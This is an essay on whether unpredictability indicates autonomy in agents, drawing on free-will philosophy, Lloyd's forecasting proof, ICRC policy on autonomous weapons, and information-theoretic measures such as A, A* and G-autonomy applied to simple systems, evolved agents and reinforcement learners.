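Even if Kane is right, a free action can still be predictable when it happens. Daniel Dennett used the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Kane accepts that Luther could be free and responsible then, provided that earlier, undetermined choices had helped make him the person he was. Likewise, the accountant can be free even if her refusal is certain today, provided that she had a real choice when she was younger. An undetermined choice may also be easy to predict, for example if one option has a 99% chance.

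A more practical argument links unpredictability to autonomy through the instructions an agent receives. Suppose a manager can predict everything her assistant does from the instructions she gave him. He seems to add nothing of his own, so he should have less autonomy than an assistant who sometimes surprises her.

The argument is right, or nearly right, about this assistant, but whether predictability is evidence of low autonomy depends on the information used to make the prediction. The accountant's colleagues predict her refusal from what they know about her. Someone who knew only the manager's instruction would wrongly predict that she'd sign. Accurate predictions from instructions alone can therefore be evidence that an agent has little autonomy from the person giving them, but accurate predictions from the agent's character are not. Even predictions from instructions alone can mislead,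 because the assistant may have agreed with every instruction so far and still be ready to refuse a bad one. The manager can't find that out until she gives him one.

### Four sources of unpredictability

An agent can be hard to forecast for several reasons, which have different implications for its autonomy.

| Source | What the forecaster lacks | Does it make the agent more autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
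| Noise | Nothing that anyone could supply | No |
| Changing surroundings | Knowledge of what the agent will meet | No |
| Hidden internal state | Access to the agent's memory, settings or plans | The state can, but hiding it does not |
| Long computation | Time or computing power | The agent's own processing can, but its length does not |

Random noise can make an agent respond differently to the same situation. A coding agent may open different files on two runs of the same task because it drew different random numbers, with no change in anything like a motivation. Luck and colleagues leave out this possibility when they write that, if an agent's external situation stays constant, any difference in its response must come from a change in its internal state, and attribute the difference to motivations.

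A system's result can also be certain even when its individual steps are random. Nowostawski and Purvis describe a system of agents named after the whole numbers from 2 upwards. The agents meet at random, and whenever one agent's number is a multiple of the other's, the agent with the multiple deletes itself. Nobody can predict the order of the meetings, but after enough of them only the agents with prime numbers are left.

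A bacterium may well be more autonomous than a thermostat, but the reason has to be something about the bacterium rather than its environment. Nowostawski and Purvis conclude that the bacterium seems more autonomous mainly because its environment is less predictable. The thermostat largely controls the temperature of its room, while the bacterium has to cope with conditions it can't control. But if someone moves the thermostat to a draughty shed where people keep opening the door, its switching becomes much harder to forecast, even though the thermostat is the same and the temperature still determines what it does.

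Hidden internal state is a better candidate. Luck and colleagues describe agents with a "hunger" that grows the longer they go without food, so the same cue can lead to different behaviour at different times. Similarly, a robot might pass its charger at noon but stop there at four o'clock because its battery has run down. This surprises a visitor who can't see the battery level. If the owner adds a battery display, the visitor can predict the stop, but the robot is as self-determined as before.

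An outside observer often can't tell hidden state from noise, because pseudo-random coin tosses look just like truly random ones. Several researchers have therefore proposed formulas for subtracting noise before attributing the rest of the behaviour to the agent.

### When forecasting takes longer than deciding

Lloyd argues that a decision can be unpredictable even without noise or secrets. He treats each decision-maker as a program that answers yes-or-no questions within a time limit, with silence counting as no. Suppose that someone had a method for forecasting any program's answer to any question within the same limit. They could number the programs and the questions and put the forecasts in a table, which might begin like this:

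| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Program 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Program 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contrary program | No | Yes | Yes |

The contrary program in the last row uses the forecasting method to defeat it. For question 1 it looks up the forecast for program 1 and gives the opposite answer, for question 2 it does the same with program 2, and so on. In Lloyd's notation, where *f(k, k)* is the forecast of program *k*'s answer to question *k*, the contrary program answers

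$$g(k) = \text{NOT } f(k,k)$$

If the method works within the time limit, so does the contrary program, so it has its own number, *g*, in the list. When the contrary program gets question *g*, it looks up the forecast of its own answer and gives the opposite, so the forecast is wrong. So no method can forecast every program's answers within the limit. For some decisions, any general method takes longer than the decision itself. A related proof by Alan Turing implies that, even with no time limit, no general method can determine for every program whether it will reach a decision.

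The programs in this argument can be deterministic. Lloyd concludes that people feel free because they can't in general know what they will decide until they have worked through the decision. He doesn't claim to settle whether they are free.

Lloyd's proof only rules out a fast method that works for every decider and every question. That is narrower than some of his descriptions of it, which say that nobody can take a short cut to a decision and that a forecaster needs on average at least as much computing effort as the decider. The proof allows quick and accurate forecasts of a particular person, and Lloyd gives an example. For years he studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, felt that anything was possible, and then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

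The argument also applies to a lot of ordinary software. Lloyd rules out the thermostat because it is too simple to model itself and people can easily predict it. A phone's operating system passes his test because it can simulate other programs and has to run its own algorithms to determine their decisions. If this kind of unpredictability were enough for autonomy, every phone would be autonomous.

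Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, object that whether a choice is free doesn't depend on how fast a computer can predict it. They imagine a cook named John, who chooses from thousands of breakfasts according to his mood and memories. One night, scientists scan John and his apartment in perfect detail and lock a computer in a safe to simulate what he will do. In the morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup, which matches the computer's result. That result is a forecast if the computer finished before breakfast, but only a matching answer if it finished afterwards. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John chose freely must be the same in both cases.

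Krumm and Müller ask instead whether the computer had to reproduce something equivalent to John's memories of his wife to get the right answer. If it did, those memories were the source of the choice, and the safe contained a second copy of the process that makes John who he is. They call this property "computational sourcehood" and conjecture that most programs have it, so that a general-purpose computer can typically reproduce a program's output only by simulating the program step by step.

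They haven't proved this, and one of their own constructions shows how hard it is to state precisely. They describe a computer that simulates another program but encrypts nearly all of its working, so it contains a copy of the program that no simple inspection would find. Even so, sourcehood is a better basis for autonomy than Lloyd's time limit because it depends on where the decision comes from. John's choice of breakfast can therefore be fully his own even if someone predicts it perfectly.

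### Autonomous from whom, and about what

Much of the literature on multi-agent systems treats autonomy as a relation. Cristiano Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) is an early source for this view. Sanchis uses a later formula by Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, in which agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B. Nowostawski and Purvis quote a similar definition by Carabelea and colleagues, in which X is autonomous with respect to Y on some matter, in some context, if Y does not impose X's behaviour on it.

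A coding agent can therefore be autonomous from its developer about which files to read but not about which to delete. Sanchis similarly counts his travelling agent as autonomous about where it goes but not about how it perceives the machines it visits, because it has only one way of perceiving them. He argues that calling a whole agent autonomous leads to paradox. Even people don't control their entire internal state or everything they do, yet nobody seriously doubts that they have some autonomy.

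Nowostawski and Purvis turn the relation into a formal test based on who supplies an agent's inputs. Agent B controls agent A in a given context if B can write to every data source A uses there. If no single agent can do this, A is relatively autonomous, and if no group of agents can do it together, A is absolutely autonomous. A chatbot that reads only its user's messages fails the test with respect to that user. It passes once it also reads the web, although this may just mean that strangers can now influence it too.

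They say this definition rests entirely on indeterminacy, but it doesn't mention forecasting. An auditor who has the agent's code and can read all of its inputs but not change them could predict everything the agent does without controlling any of it. Under the formal definition, the agent may be autonomous from everyone, but under their informal claim it has no autonomy from the auditor's point of view.

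Luck and d'Inverno define autonomy as the ability to generate one's own goals, and they resist treating it as relative. In *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, Luck and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't lose its autonomy by depending on another agent for a particular goal. They also warn that this kind of autonomy could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles.

### Unpredictable weapons

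The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has had to separate autonomy from unpredictability in its proposals for the laws of war. An ICRC position paper (2026) defines autonomous weapons by their independence from people, as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The ICRC adds that the user can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

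By that description, every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some extent, and an earlier ICRC working paper (2019) called the consequences of using them unpredictable for much the same reason. Yet the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* sets out recommendations, dated 12 May 2021, to prohibit certain types and strictly regulate the rest. The ICRC wanted states to expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because of their indiscriminate effects. It meant weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the category as weapons whose operator can't predict the outcome of the use of force.

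Some warships have defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, while soldiers oversee the system but don't approve each strike. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, gave this example in an AFP interview that appeared in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. He considers the risks relatively limited on the high seas, against missiles with identifiable signatures. The crew may not know when a missile will arrive, but they have a good idea of what the system will shoot at.

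He was more worried about loitering munitions, which search for an enemy radar and dive onto it. The radar might be on infrastructure that civilians also use. Such a munition could follow a very simple rule, and the uncertainty would come almost entirely from its surroundings. That uncertainty wouldn't make it any more autonomous than the ship's defences, but it could make it much more dangerous to civilians, so a rule about unpredictable weapons has to cover it.

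The ICRC still wants the prohibition, with slightly different wording. In June 2026, an ICRC advocacy paper listed unpredictable autonomous weapons among those to prohibit, along with weapons that target people directly. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, urged states to keep a clause in a draft UN text that bans the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. The word "limited" matters because a weapon's effects can be predictable without being limited, as when a commander is certain that a weapon will hit everyone in a village.

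The draft deals with human control separately. One paragraph requires human judgement and control, and others require a weapon to be adequately predictable and reliable in how it identifies, selects and engages targets. The ICRC considers predictability essential to meaningful human control, since an operator who can't foresee what a weapon will do has little basis for deciding whether to launch it.

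None of this is binding yet. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a review conference in Geneva in November gave governments two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

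## Can a calculation separate autonomy from noise?

People who watch an agent only from outside often can't tell the effects of its hidden state from noise. Someone who can also look inside can forecast its behavior with and without that state and compare the two forecasts. In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008), Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues tentatively proposed a formula based on this comparison. It measures self-determination rather than independence from people. Unlike measures that assume a goal, it requires only the states of the agent and its surroundings over time.

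### Subtracting the noise

Suppose two forecasters try to predict an agent's next state. Both know the history of its surroundings, but only the second knows the agent's present state. With the robot that stops to recharge, the first forecaster is the visitor and the second is the owner with the battery display. The formula subtracts the second forecaster's uncertainty from the first's:

$$A = H(S_{n+1} \mid E_{\text{past}}) - H(S_{n+1} \mid S_n, E_{\text{past}})$$

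Here *S_n* is the agent's state at step *n*, *E_past* is the history of its environment, and *H(X | Y)* is the entropy of *X* for someone who knows *Y*. The first term is an outside observer's uncertainty about the agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) describes it as a measure of "non-heteronomy", meaning that the history of the environment does not determine the agent. The second term is the noise that remains when the observer also knows the agent's state. The difference, *A*, is the uncertainty that the agent's own state resolves.

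The formula is a form of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

If a fridge door is open half the time, the light inside has 1 bit of entropy for someone who can't see the door and 0 bits for someone who can. The mutual information between the door and the light is the difference, 1 bit. *A* is the mutual information between an agent's successive states, given the history of its surroundings.

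Bertschinger and colleagues also proposed a companion measure that ignores the surroundings:

$$A^* = I(S_{n+1};S_n) = H(S_{n+1}) - H(S_{n+1} \mid S_n)$$

They prefer *A* when the agent can't influence its surroundings, because any connection between the two must then come from the surroundings, and it makes sense to discount it. They prefer *A\** when the agent fully controls its surroundings, because the surroundings then only reflect what the agent has done, and discounting them would discount the agent's own influence.

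### Six one-bit systems

The two measures are easy to check by hand on systems whose state is a single bit, 0 or 1. In the table below, the surroundings produce a fair coin toss at every step that the system can't influence. The observer knows each system's rule and sees the outside tosses. All figures are in bits.

| System | Next state | Uncertainty from outside | Noise | *A* | *A\** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
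| Fair coin | 0 or 1 at random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | Same as the latest outside toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternator | Opposite of its present state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreliable alternator | Opposite of its present state with probability 0.9, otherwise unchanged | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Exclusive-or | Switches if the outside toss is 1, stays the same if it is 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

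An outside observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin, and knowing its internal state doesn't reduce that, so the two terms cancel. With the alternator, the observer doesn't know whether it shows 1 on the odd steps or the even ones. Seeing its present state removes that uncertainty, so the alternator scores the full bit. The unreliable alternator is just as uncertain from outside, but someone who knows its state still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the same as for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

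Noise scores 0. The share-trading program that buys or sells according to a random chip gets 0 whether one counts the chip as part of the program or part of its surroundings. A clock that alternates between two states gets the maximum score for a one-bit system, because an engineer who can see its current state can predict the next one perfectly. This contradicts Nowostawski and Purvis's claim that a predictable process has no autonomy, at least if "autonomy" means self-determination.

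The exclusive-or system is harder to interpret. The outside toss reveals whether the system will switch, but not which state it will end up in. Its present state doesn't reveal whether it will switch. Together they determine the next state completely. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, show that *A* and *A\** are two ways of dividing the same total:

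$$I(S_n,E_n;S_{n+1}) = A^* + I(S_{n+1};E_n \mid S_n) = A + I(S_{n+1};E_n)$$

The left-hand side is the total information that the system and its surroundings together give about the next state. The first division assigns the system the information that its state gives alone, and assigns the surroundings the remainder. The second division starts with the surroundings and assigns the system the remainder. In the exclusive-or system, neither gives any information alone, so the whole bit is remainder and goes to whichever side is counted second. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that one can't attribute causation to either side alone in such cases. A score of *A* = 1 therefore doesn't show that the exclusive-or system is as self-determined as the alternator.

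### Stored noise and hidden starting points

The subtraction removes new noise but not old noise that the system has stored. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin once, when it first starts, and keeps the result forever. An outside observer who missed the toss has 1 bit of uncertainty about each later state. Someone who can see the present state has none, so *A* is 1 bit, the same as for the alternator. If the system tossed the coin again at every step, *A* would be 0.

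Pseudo-random numbers cause a bigger problem. Suppose a generator with a 32-bit internal state goes through all its possible values in a fixed order. An observer who doesn't know the starting value has 32 bits of uncertainty about the next value, but knowing the current value would remove all of it. The generator therefore has an *A* of 32 bits, compared with 1 for the alternator, although it only produces numbers that look random. If the observer instead treats only the generator's printed coin tosses as its state, each toss reveals almost nothing about the next, and *A* falls to about 0.

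These scores also depend on what the observer knows. The alternator scores 1 bit only because the observer doesn't know its phase. If she set it to 0 and counted the steps, both terms would be 0, even though the alternator would work the same way, with each state determining the next.

In *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, Bown and Martin (2012) found a similar problem with a tape player. It plays its tape whatever the musicians around it do, and anyone who has heard the tape often enough can predict its future output perfectly from its past output. By these measures it looks self-determined, yet few people would call it an autonomous musician. Bown and Martin consider two solutions. One is to say that a completely predictable system isn't autonomous. The other is to measure different variables, such as which tape is in the machine, whether it is playing and how loud it is. A person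 sets all of these, so measuring them shows the player's lack of autonomy.

The second solution is better because the first would also rule out the accountant who always refuses to sign false accounts. The second also explains what is missing from the tape player, which determines the next note but not which piece to play.

### Two lamps

When an agent and its surroundings influence each other, a record of their behaviour may not show which one controls the other. For example, two lamps, X and Y, might both switch once a second, so that one is always on while the other is off. In one arrangement, a timer flips X every second, and Y copies X's state from a second earlier. In the other, the timer flips Y, and X copies Y with the same delay. A film of the lamps would look the same in both cases.

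Now treat X as the agent and Y as its surroundings. An observer can predict X from Y, so *A* is 0, and can also predict X from X itself, so *A\** is 1. The data are identical in both arrangements, so these values are too. But X should get 1 bit when it has the timer, which makes *A* wrong in that arrangement, and 0 when it copies Y, which makes *A\** wrong in the other. This fits the advice about when to use each measure, but an observer who has only the film can't tell which advice applies.

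An experimenter can find out whether X has the timer or copies Y by switching X out of turn. If X has the timer, it keeps alternating from its new state and stays out of step with its old pattern. If X copies Y, it returns to its old pattern within a second. Bertschinger and colleagues used this principle to define a "causal" version of their measure, for cases where it is known how the system and its surroundings interact.

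Interventions also help with agents whose internal state never changes. The accountant has refused every request for thirty years, so her record looks like that of the constant system, which has an *A* of 0. The record can't show that her values determine the refusal, because those values have never changed. If someone could change them and leave the request as it was, she would presumably sign. Nobody can do that experiment on an accountant, but it is often easy with software, since a developer can copy an agent, edit its memory and run both versions on the same input.

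### A version based on forecast errors

In *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (2007), Anil Seth proposed G-autonomy, a measure that doesn't need a list of possible states. It adapts Granger causality, a method from economics in which one series of measurements "causes" another if its past values improve forecasts of the other. G-autonomy instead measures how much a variable's own past improves a forecast of that variable that already uses the past of outside variables.

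Vančo (2012), in *Quantification of causal interactions in complex systems*, a master's thesis, gives the formula:

$$\text{G-autonomy} = \ln \frac{\text{var}(\varepsilon)}{\text{var}(\varepsilon')}$$

Here *ε* is the error of a forecast made only from outside variables, *ε′* is the error when the forecast also uses the variable's own past, and var is the variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread. To measure the G-autonomy of a simulated fox, a researcher might first predict its movements from the positions of the rabbits, then predict them again using the fox's earlier movements as well. If the variance of the errors falls from 4 to 1, the fox's G-autonomy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the variance doesn't fall, the score is ln 1, or 0.

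This is close to the subtraction in *A*. For variables with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, entropy depends on the logarithm of the variance, so the log of the ratio is a difference between two entropies, apart from a constant factor. Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that the original causal measure is equivalent to transfer entropy for such variables. Transfer entropy is the information that one series provides about the next value of another, beyond what the other's own past provides.

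The two approaches can disagree when the variables aren't Gaussian. The usual Granger method makes linear forecasts, which multiply each past value by a fixed weight and add the results. If the states of the six systems are written as +1 and −1, the coin still scores 0 and the unreliable alternator scores about 1.02. The perfect alternator's score has no upper limit because its forecast error falls to zero. The exclusive-or system scores 0, although its *A* is 1 bit, because no weighted sum of its past state and the outside toss improves the forecast. A score of 0 may therefore mean that the agent's past doesn't matter, or that it matters in a way a linear forecast misses.

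Seth tested the measure on a simulation of predators and prey, and reports in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) that evolutionary adaptation enhanced autonomy. Bown and Martin think this result and Seth's results for a flocking model match intuition well. That is a reasonable first check, but intuition is unreliable in the disputed cases of clocks, which score highly, and tape players, which seem to. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) later argued for reformulating G-autonomy as part of work on groups of variables.

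An unrecorded influence can also raise a variable's G-autonomy and make it look self-determined. Vančo warns that when two variables both depend on a third that nobody has measured, the Granger method may indicate a causal link between them that doesn't exist. A similar error can affect the score of a single variable. Suppose a researcher records the outdoor temperature and when a heater is on, but not the room temperature. The heater usually stays on for several minutes, so its own past helps to predict its state, and it appears to have some autonomy. Much of that score should disappear once the researcher includes the room temperature.

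### Ninety-seven evolved agents

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared *A*, *A\** and many other measures on simulated agents small enough to inspect completely. Each agent was a network of on-off units, with up to five sensors, four hidden units and three motors. Mutation and selection shaped each unit's connections and function, so agents that did the same job could have very different internal structures.

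The job was to follow a path across a grid. Sensors told the agent whether it was on the path, off it or at a turn, and a symbol at each turn indicated left or right. Albantakis used three versions of the task:

| Turn symbols | Agents that completed every path | *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with fixed meanings | 50 of 50 | Near 0 bits |
| Two, with new meanings in each trial | 31 of 50 | About 1 bit |
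| Four, with new meanings in each trial | 16 of 50 | About 1 bit |

She ran 50 separate evolutions for each version, took one agent from the last generation of each, and compared the 97 agents that completed every path. To calculate *A*, she treated the last four steps of an agent's sensor readings as the history of its surroundings.

When the symbols had fixed meanings, evolution could build the right response to each symbol into the network. When the meanings changed, an agent could do well by working out at the start of a trial which symbol meant left and remembering it. Albantakis thinks the 1 bit in the two-symbol version is probably this memory. Agents may not have needed more memory for four symbols, since none of the 16 successful agents used both of the sensors that distinguished the four symbols, and two used neither.

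*A* hardly varied among agents with the same task, even though their networks differed, so it seems to have measured the demands of the task more than anything specific to the agent. *A\** varied more, and the agents with the highest values in each version had hidden units that formed loops.

All of these agents were deterministic, which makes a large difference to *A*. Anyone who knows a deterministic agent's state and sensor readings can work out its next state exactly, so the noise term is 0 and the formula shrinks to

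$$A = H(S_{n+1} \mid E_{\text{past}})$$

A deterministic agent has no noise for the formula to separate from autonomy. Its *A* is therefore how unpredictable it is to someone who can see its surroundings but not its internal state, so a higher *A* always means the agent is harder to predict from outside.

### How much history to count

The result then depends heavily on how much of the surroundings' history the observer takes into account. For example, if a system only stores the last two outside tosses, *A* is 1 bit for an observer who has seen only the latest toss, because one of the two stored values is still unknown, but 0 for an observer who has seen both and can predict the whole state.

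Albantakis suspects that the agents' single bit would shrink in the same way. The meaning of the turn symbols came from the surroundings, so an observer with a longer record of the sensors might work it out too. She warns that with a long enough history, *A* may capture only random noise within the agent's units. The formula subtracts noise, but the stored coin toss shows how some can remain. A complete record of the surroundings accounts for everything the agent has learned from them, leaving only the random results it has stored.

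Observers who use a short history count the agent's memories of its surroundings as self-determination, while those who use a complete history count none of what it has learned. A complete history of the accountant would include her upbringing and everything else that ever happened to her, and might leave very little of her character that counts as self-determined. Libertarians about free will might accept that conclusion if the past fixed all her choices, but for most other purposes the standard is too strict. Albantakis argues that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings and that measures shouldn't discount it altogether. In a 2009 research report for the Max Planck Institute, Bertschinger also describes a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory in simple systems.

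### State and action

Albantakis also calculated *A* from interventions, giving equal weight to every state the agents could be in rather than using only the states they went through during the task. This causal version was again higher for the agents that faced changing symbols, but it varied considerably among agents with the same task. Its correlation with the observed version was 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. The causal values were higher than the observed ones, partly because the input states were more varied and partly because internal states affected one another more strongly than the observed behaviour showed.

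With equal weights, the score reflects what the mechanism could do, including in states it may never reach, so an agent could score high for an elaborate response to an emergency that never happens. The causal version of *A\** that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed sets each state as often as it occurs in practice, so it describes the agent in normal operation.

Another of her measures is the share of the direct causes of an agent's motor outputs that lies in its hidden units rather than its sensors. This share varied widely within each version of the task and did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. One network had a low causal *A* although its hidden units contributed a large share, and another had a moderate causal *A* although its hidden units contributed little.

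A coding agent might keep detailed notes but never use them to choose its commands. If its notes depended heavily on its earlier notes, it would have a high *A*, even though every command it ran followed directly from the latest error message. A high *A* shows only that the agent's state shapes its next state, so someone who wants to know whether the agent determines its own conduct needs the measure of action.

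Under causal measures, two agents with identical behaviour can also have different degrees of autonomy because they work differently inside. Albantakis accepts this awkward consequence. It means that an evaluator who can only send an agent inputs and read its outputs couldn't measure its autonomy in this sense.

### Agents that learn from rewards

In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (2022), Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues applied the measures to reinforcement-learning agents during training. These agents improve by trial and error, guided by rewards. In one task, the agent had to copy a repeating pattern of symbols (2, 1, 1). In some rounds the agent could see the pattern, but in others it saw only zeros and had to rely on memory. The agent couldn't affect the pattern, so *A* was the appropriate measure.

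The researchers varied the chance of a hidden round from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained 30 agents at each setting. *A* was a small part of the total information that the agent's memory and surroundings gave about its next memory state when the pattern was hidden at most half the time, and the largest part when it was hidden more often. Because the total also changed, *A* fell in bits over some of the range while its share of the total rose. Whether an agent had become more autonomous there depended on which of the two measures the researchers reported.

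They also tested whether the measures could predict how agents would cope with misleading input, by giving the trained agents a wrong symbol 20% of the time in the visible rounds. They used the part of *A* that comes from the agent's memory alone, leaving out the part that requires memory and surroundings together. This part correlated more strongly with success under noise when the agents had trained on mostly hidden patterns. That is useful evidence that it is related to behaviour, and the researchers suggest that it might be a better measure of autonomy than *A* as a whole. By this measure, the exclusive-or system would score 0 instead of 1. But researchers haven't agreed on which of several methods to use to split the information.

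In the other task, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid to collect food that appeared in the corners. It gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for every move. The agent had no memory that the researchers could read, so they defined its internal state as the corner or corners it was heading for. They considered *A\** the better measure here because the agent affected its surroundings by eating the food.

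Both autonomy measures fell as the agent approached the best possible strategy. Ingel and colleagues suggest that this strategy leaves the agent less room to vary. For instance, when food rarely vanished before the agent arrived, the best strategy was to always chase it. The agent's current state then added no information about its next state beyond what the food's position provided.

Getting better at a task can therefore lower an agent's measured autonomy. Bown and Martin quote Bertschinger and colleagues, who note that someone who knows what is best for a system in a certain environment may be able to predict its behaviour from the environment alone. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore required an adaptive system to be capable of pursuing different objectives in the same environment. The food-seeking agent does not meet this requirement, however skilled it is, because it has only one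 objective.

### Where the agent ends

All of these measures require a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) assumes that the boundary stays fixed, and leaves open how to treat systems that grow. Krakauer and colleagues tried to calculate the boundary for biological individuals, which don't always have an obvious edge. An ant colony is made of separate animals, and a virus can reproduce only with the machinery of the cell it infects. The researchers hoped that visitors to another planet could use such a method to identify individuals without knowing what life there looked like.

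The method starts with a few variables, adds others one at a time and checks whether autonomy rises. If it doesn't, the new variable belongs to the surroundings. The weakness is that *A* and *A\** never fall as the system grows. Adding an unrelated clock in the next room would raise both by 1 bit if the clock were an alternator with an unknown phase. A search for the highest score would therefore add unrelated variables like this one to the system.

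Krakauer and colleagues have a second test that helps with this. They also measure how much new information flows into the system from its surroundings:

$$nC = I(S_{n+1};E_n \mid S_n)$$

They count an addition as part of the individual if autonomy rises and this flow falls. The unrelated clock fails the second test because adding it doesn't change the flow. Adding a robot's battery to a description of its movements should pass, since the battery explains stops that otherwise seem to have no cause.

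Even with a good boundary, a measure of autonomy can fail when the agent stops existing. Bertschinger and colleagues tested their measure on gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. According to Bown and Martin, gliders have measurable autonomy while they cross open space, because each glider's state is crucial for predicting its next one. But most collisions destroy the glider, and a measure based on its state can't be calculated after that.

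How autonomous an agent is also depends on the timescale. Bown and Martin describe a driverless car whose passenger gives it an address and then makes a phone call. From one second to the next, the car is self-determined, because its speed can be predicted largely from its own state and not at all from the passenger's activity. Over an afternoon, the passenger controls the car, because the passenger's instructions to go to a café, a school and the shops predict its location very well.

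### Too many states to count

The six one-bit systems have exact probabilities, but researchers usually have to estimate probabilities from a record of behaviour. In the pattern task, Ingel and colleagues did this by counting. The agent's memory could take a huge range of values, so they sorted the values into 15 bins. With six states for the surroundings, there were 15 × 15 × 6 = 1,350 possible combinations of present memory, next memory and surroundings, but each measurement used only 600 steps.

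With much larger state spaces, counting can make pure noise look like autonomy. Suppose a system consists of 20 fair coins that are all tossed again at every step. It has about a million possible states, so a record of 600 steps will probably contain no repeats. Each state in the record is then followed by only one other, so in a naive count every state appears to determine the next. The estimated noise is 0 and the estimated *A\** is about 9 bits, although the true *A\** is 0.

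Continuous states bring another problem. *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (2015) shows that as measurements become finer, mutual information grows without limit in a deterministic system but stays finite in a noisy one. For example, if an observer starts without knowing the time and records the position of a smoothly moving clock hand to the nearest of 60 marks, successive positions share 5.9 bits. With 600 marks, successive positions of the same hand share 9.2 bits. Comparisons between two agents therefore make sense only at a stated resolution. *Quantifying Mechanical Intelligence in Legged Robots with Information Theory* (2026) adds that researchers have to estimate mutual information for nonlinear systems, because the simple formula for linear systems doesn't apply.

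A coding agent built on a language model has an enormous number of possible states, because its state includes the text it has read and written so far. That text may run to many pages and hardly ever repeats exactly, so counting states is infeasible unless someone first reduces the text to a summary, such as the agent's current plan or the file it is editing. The score then depends on which summary they choose.

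The noise term is easier to measure than the uncertainty from outside, because a developer with access to the language model's probabilities can calculate the entropy of the next token directly. To measure the uncertainty from outside, the developer would have to run the agent many times in the same surroundings, but the agent changes its surroundings as it works. If it edits a different file in one run, the tests give different results. The developer could replay fixed results whatever the agent did, but those results might make no sense to an agent that had acted differently.

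Even a perfect measurement of *A* could count noise as autonomy. Suppose a coding agent picks at random from eight equally likely plans, writes its choice in its notes and then follows it. Someone who sees only the agent's inputs has 3 bits of uncertainty about the plan, and someone who can read the notes has none, so the plan contributes 3 bits to *A*. If the developer switches off the random sampling, the agent chooses the same plan every time and the contribution falls to 0, although the developer has removed only noise.

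## Does knowing an agent's goal make it predictable?

Measuring *A* requires access to an agent's internal states, and an agent built on a language model has too many to count. People predict one another without that access by working out what the other person is trying to achieve. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what he is predicting when he calls Garry Kasparov a better chess player than Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so in any position he would guess the same next move for both, the best one he could find himself. He can still predict the result of the game, which he expects Kasparov to win.

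### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky gives a similar example, in which a friend drives him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict the turns but is confident they will arrive. To be confident, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. He doesn't have to know where in the city they start, although most forecasts work forward from a starting point.

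He later called this state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. According to the entry *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, as a program becomes more intelligent than its observer, the observer grows less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. The entry's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of its moves could play as well as it did by making those moves.

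Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer considers them equally likely. Its next move has 4.3 bits of entropy for her. If she gives Deep Blue a 99% chance of winning, the game's result has only 0.08 bits.

The observer's confidence about the result doesn't come from her forecasts of the moves. Arbital describes a hypothetical program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random using her own probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. She would give the same odds on the next move of either program, but she would expect a much easier game against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought very unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, whereas a very unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

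This comparison helps to answer the objection that a predictable result after unpredictable steps isn't enough to show that something has a goal. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a pinball takes an unpredictable path but always ends up in the hole. Another, in a LessWrong discussion titled *Seq Rerun: Belief in Intelligence*, noted that nobody can predict a fair coin toss, yet about half of a long series will be heads. They are right, but the odds of each toss are enough to forecast the total number of heads, whereas the observer's odds on each of Deep Blue's moves would give her the wrong forecast unless she also assumes that the program is playing to win.

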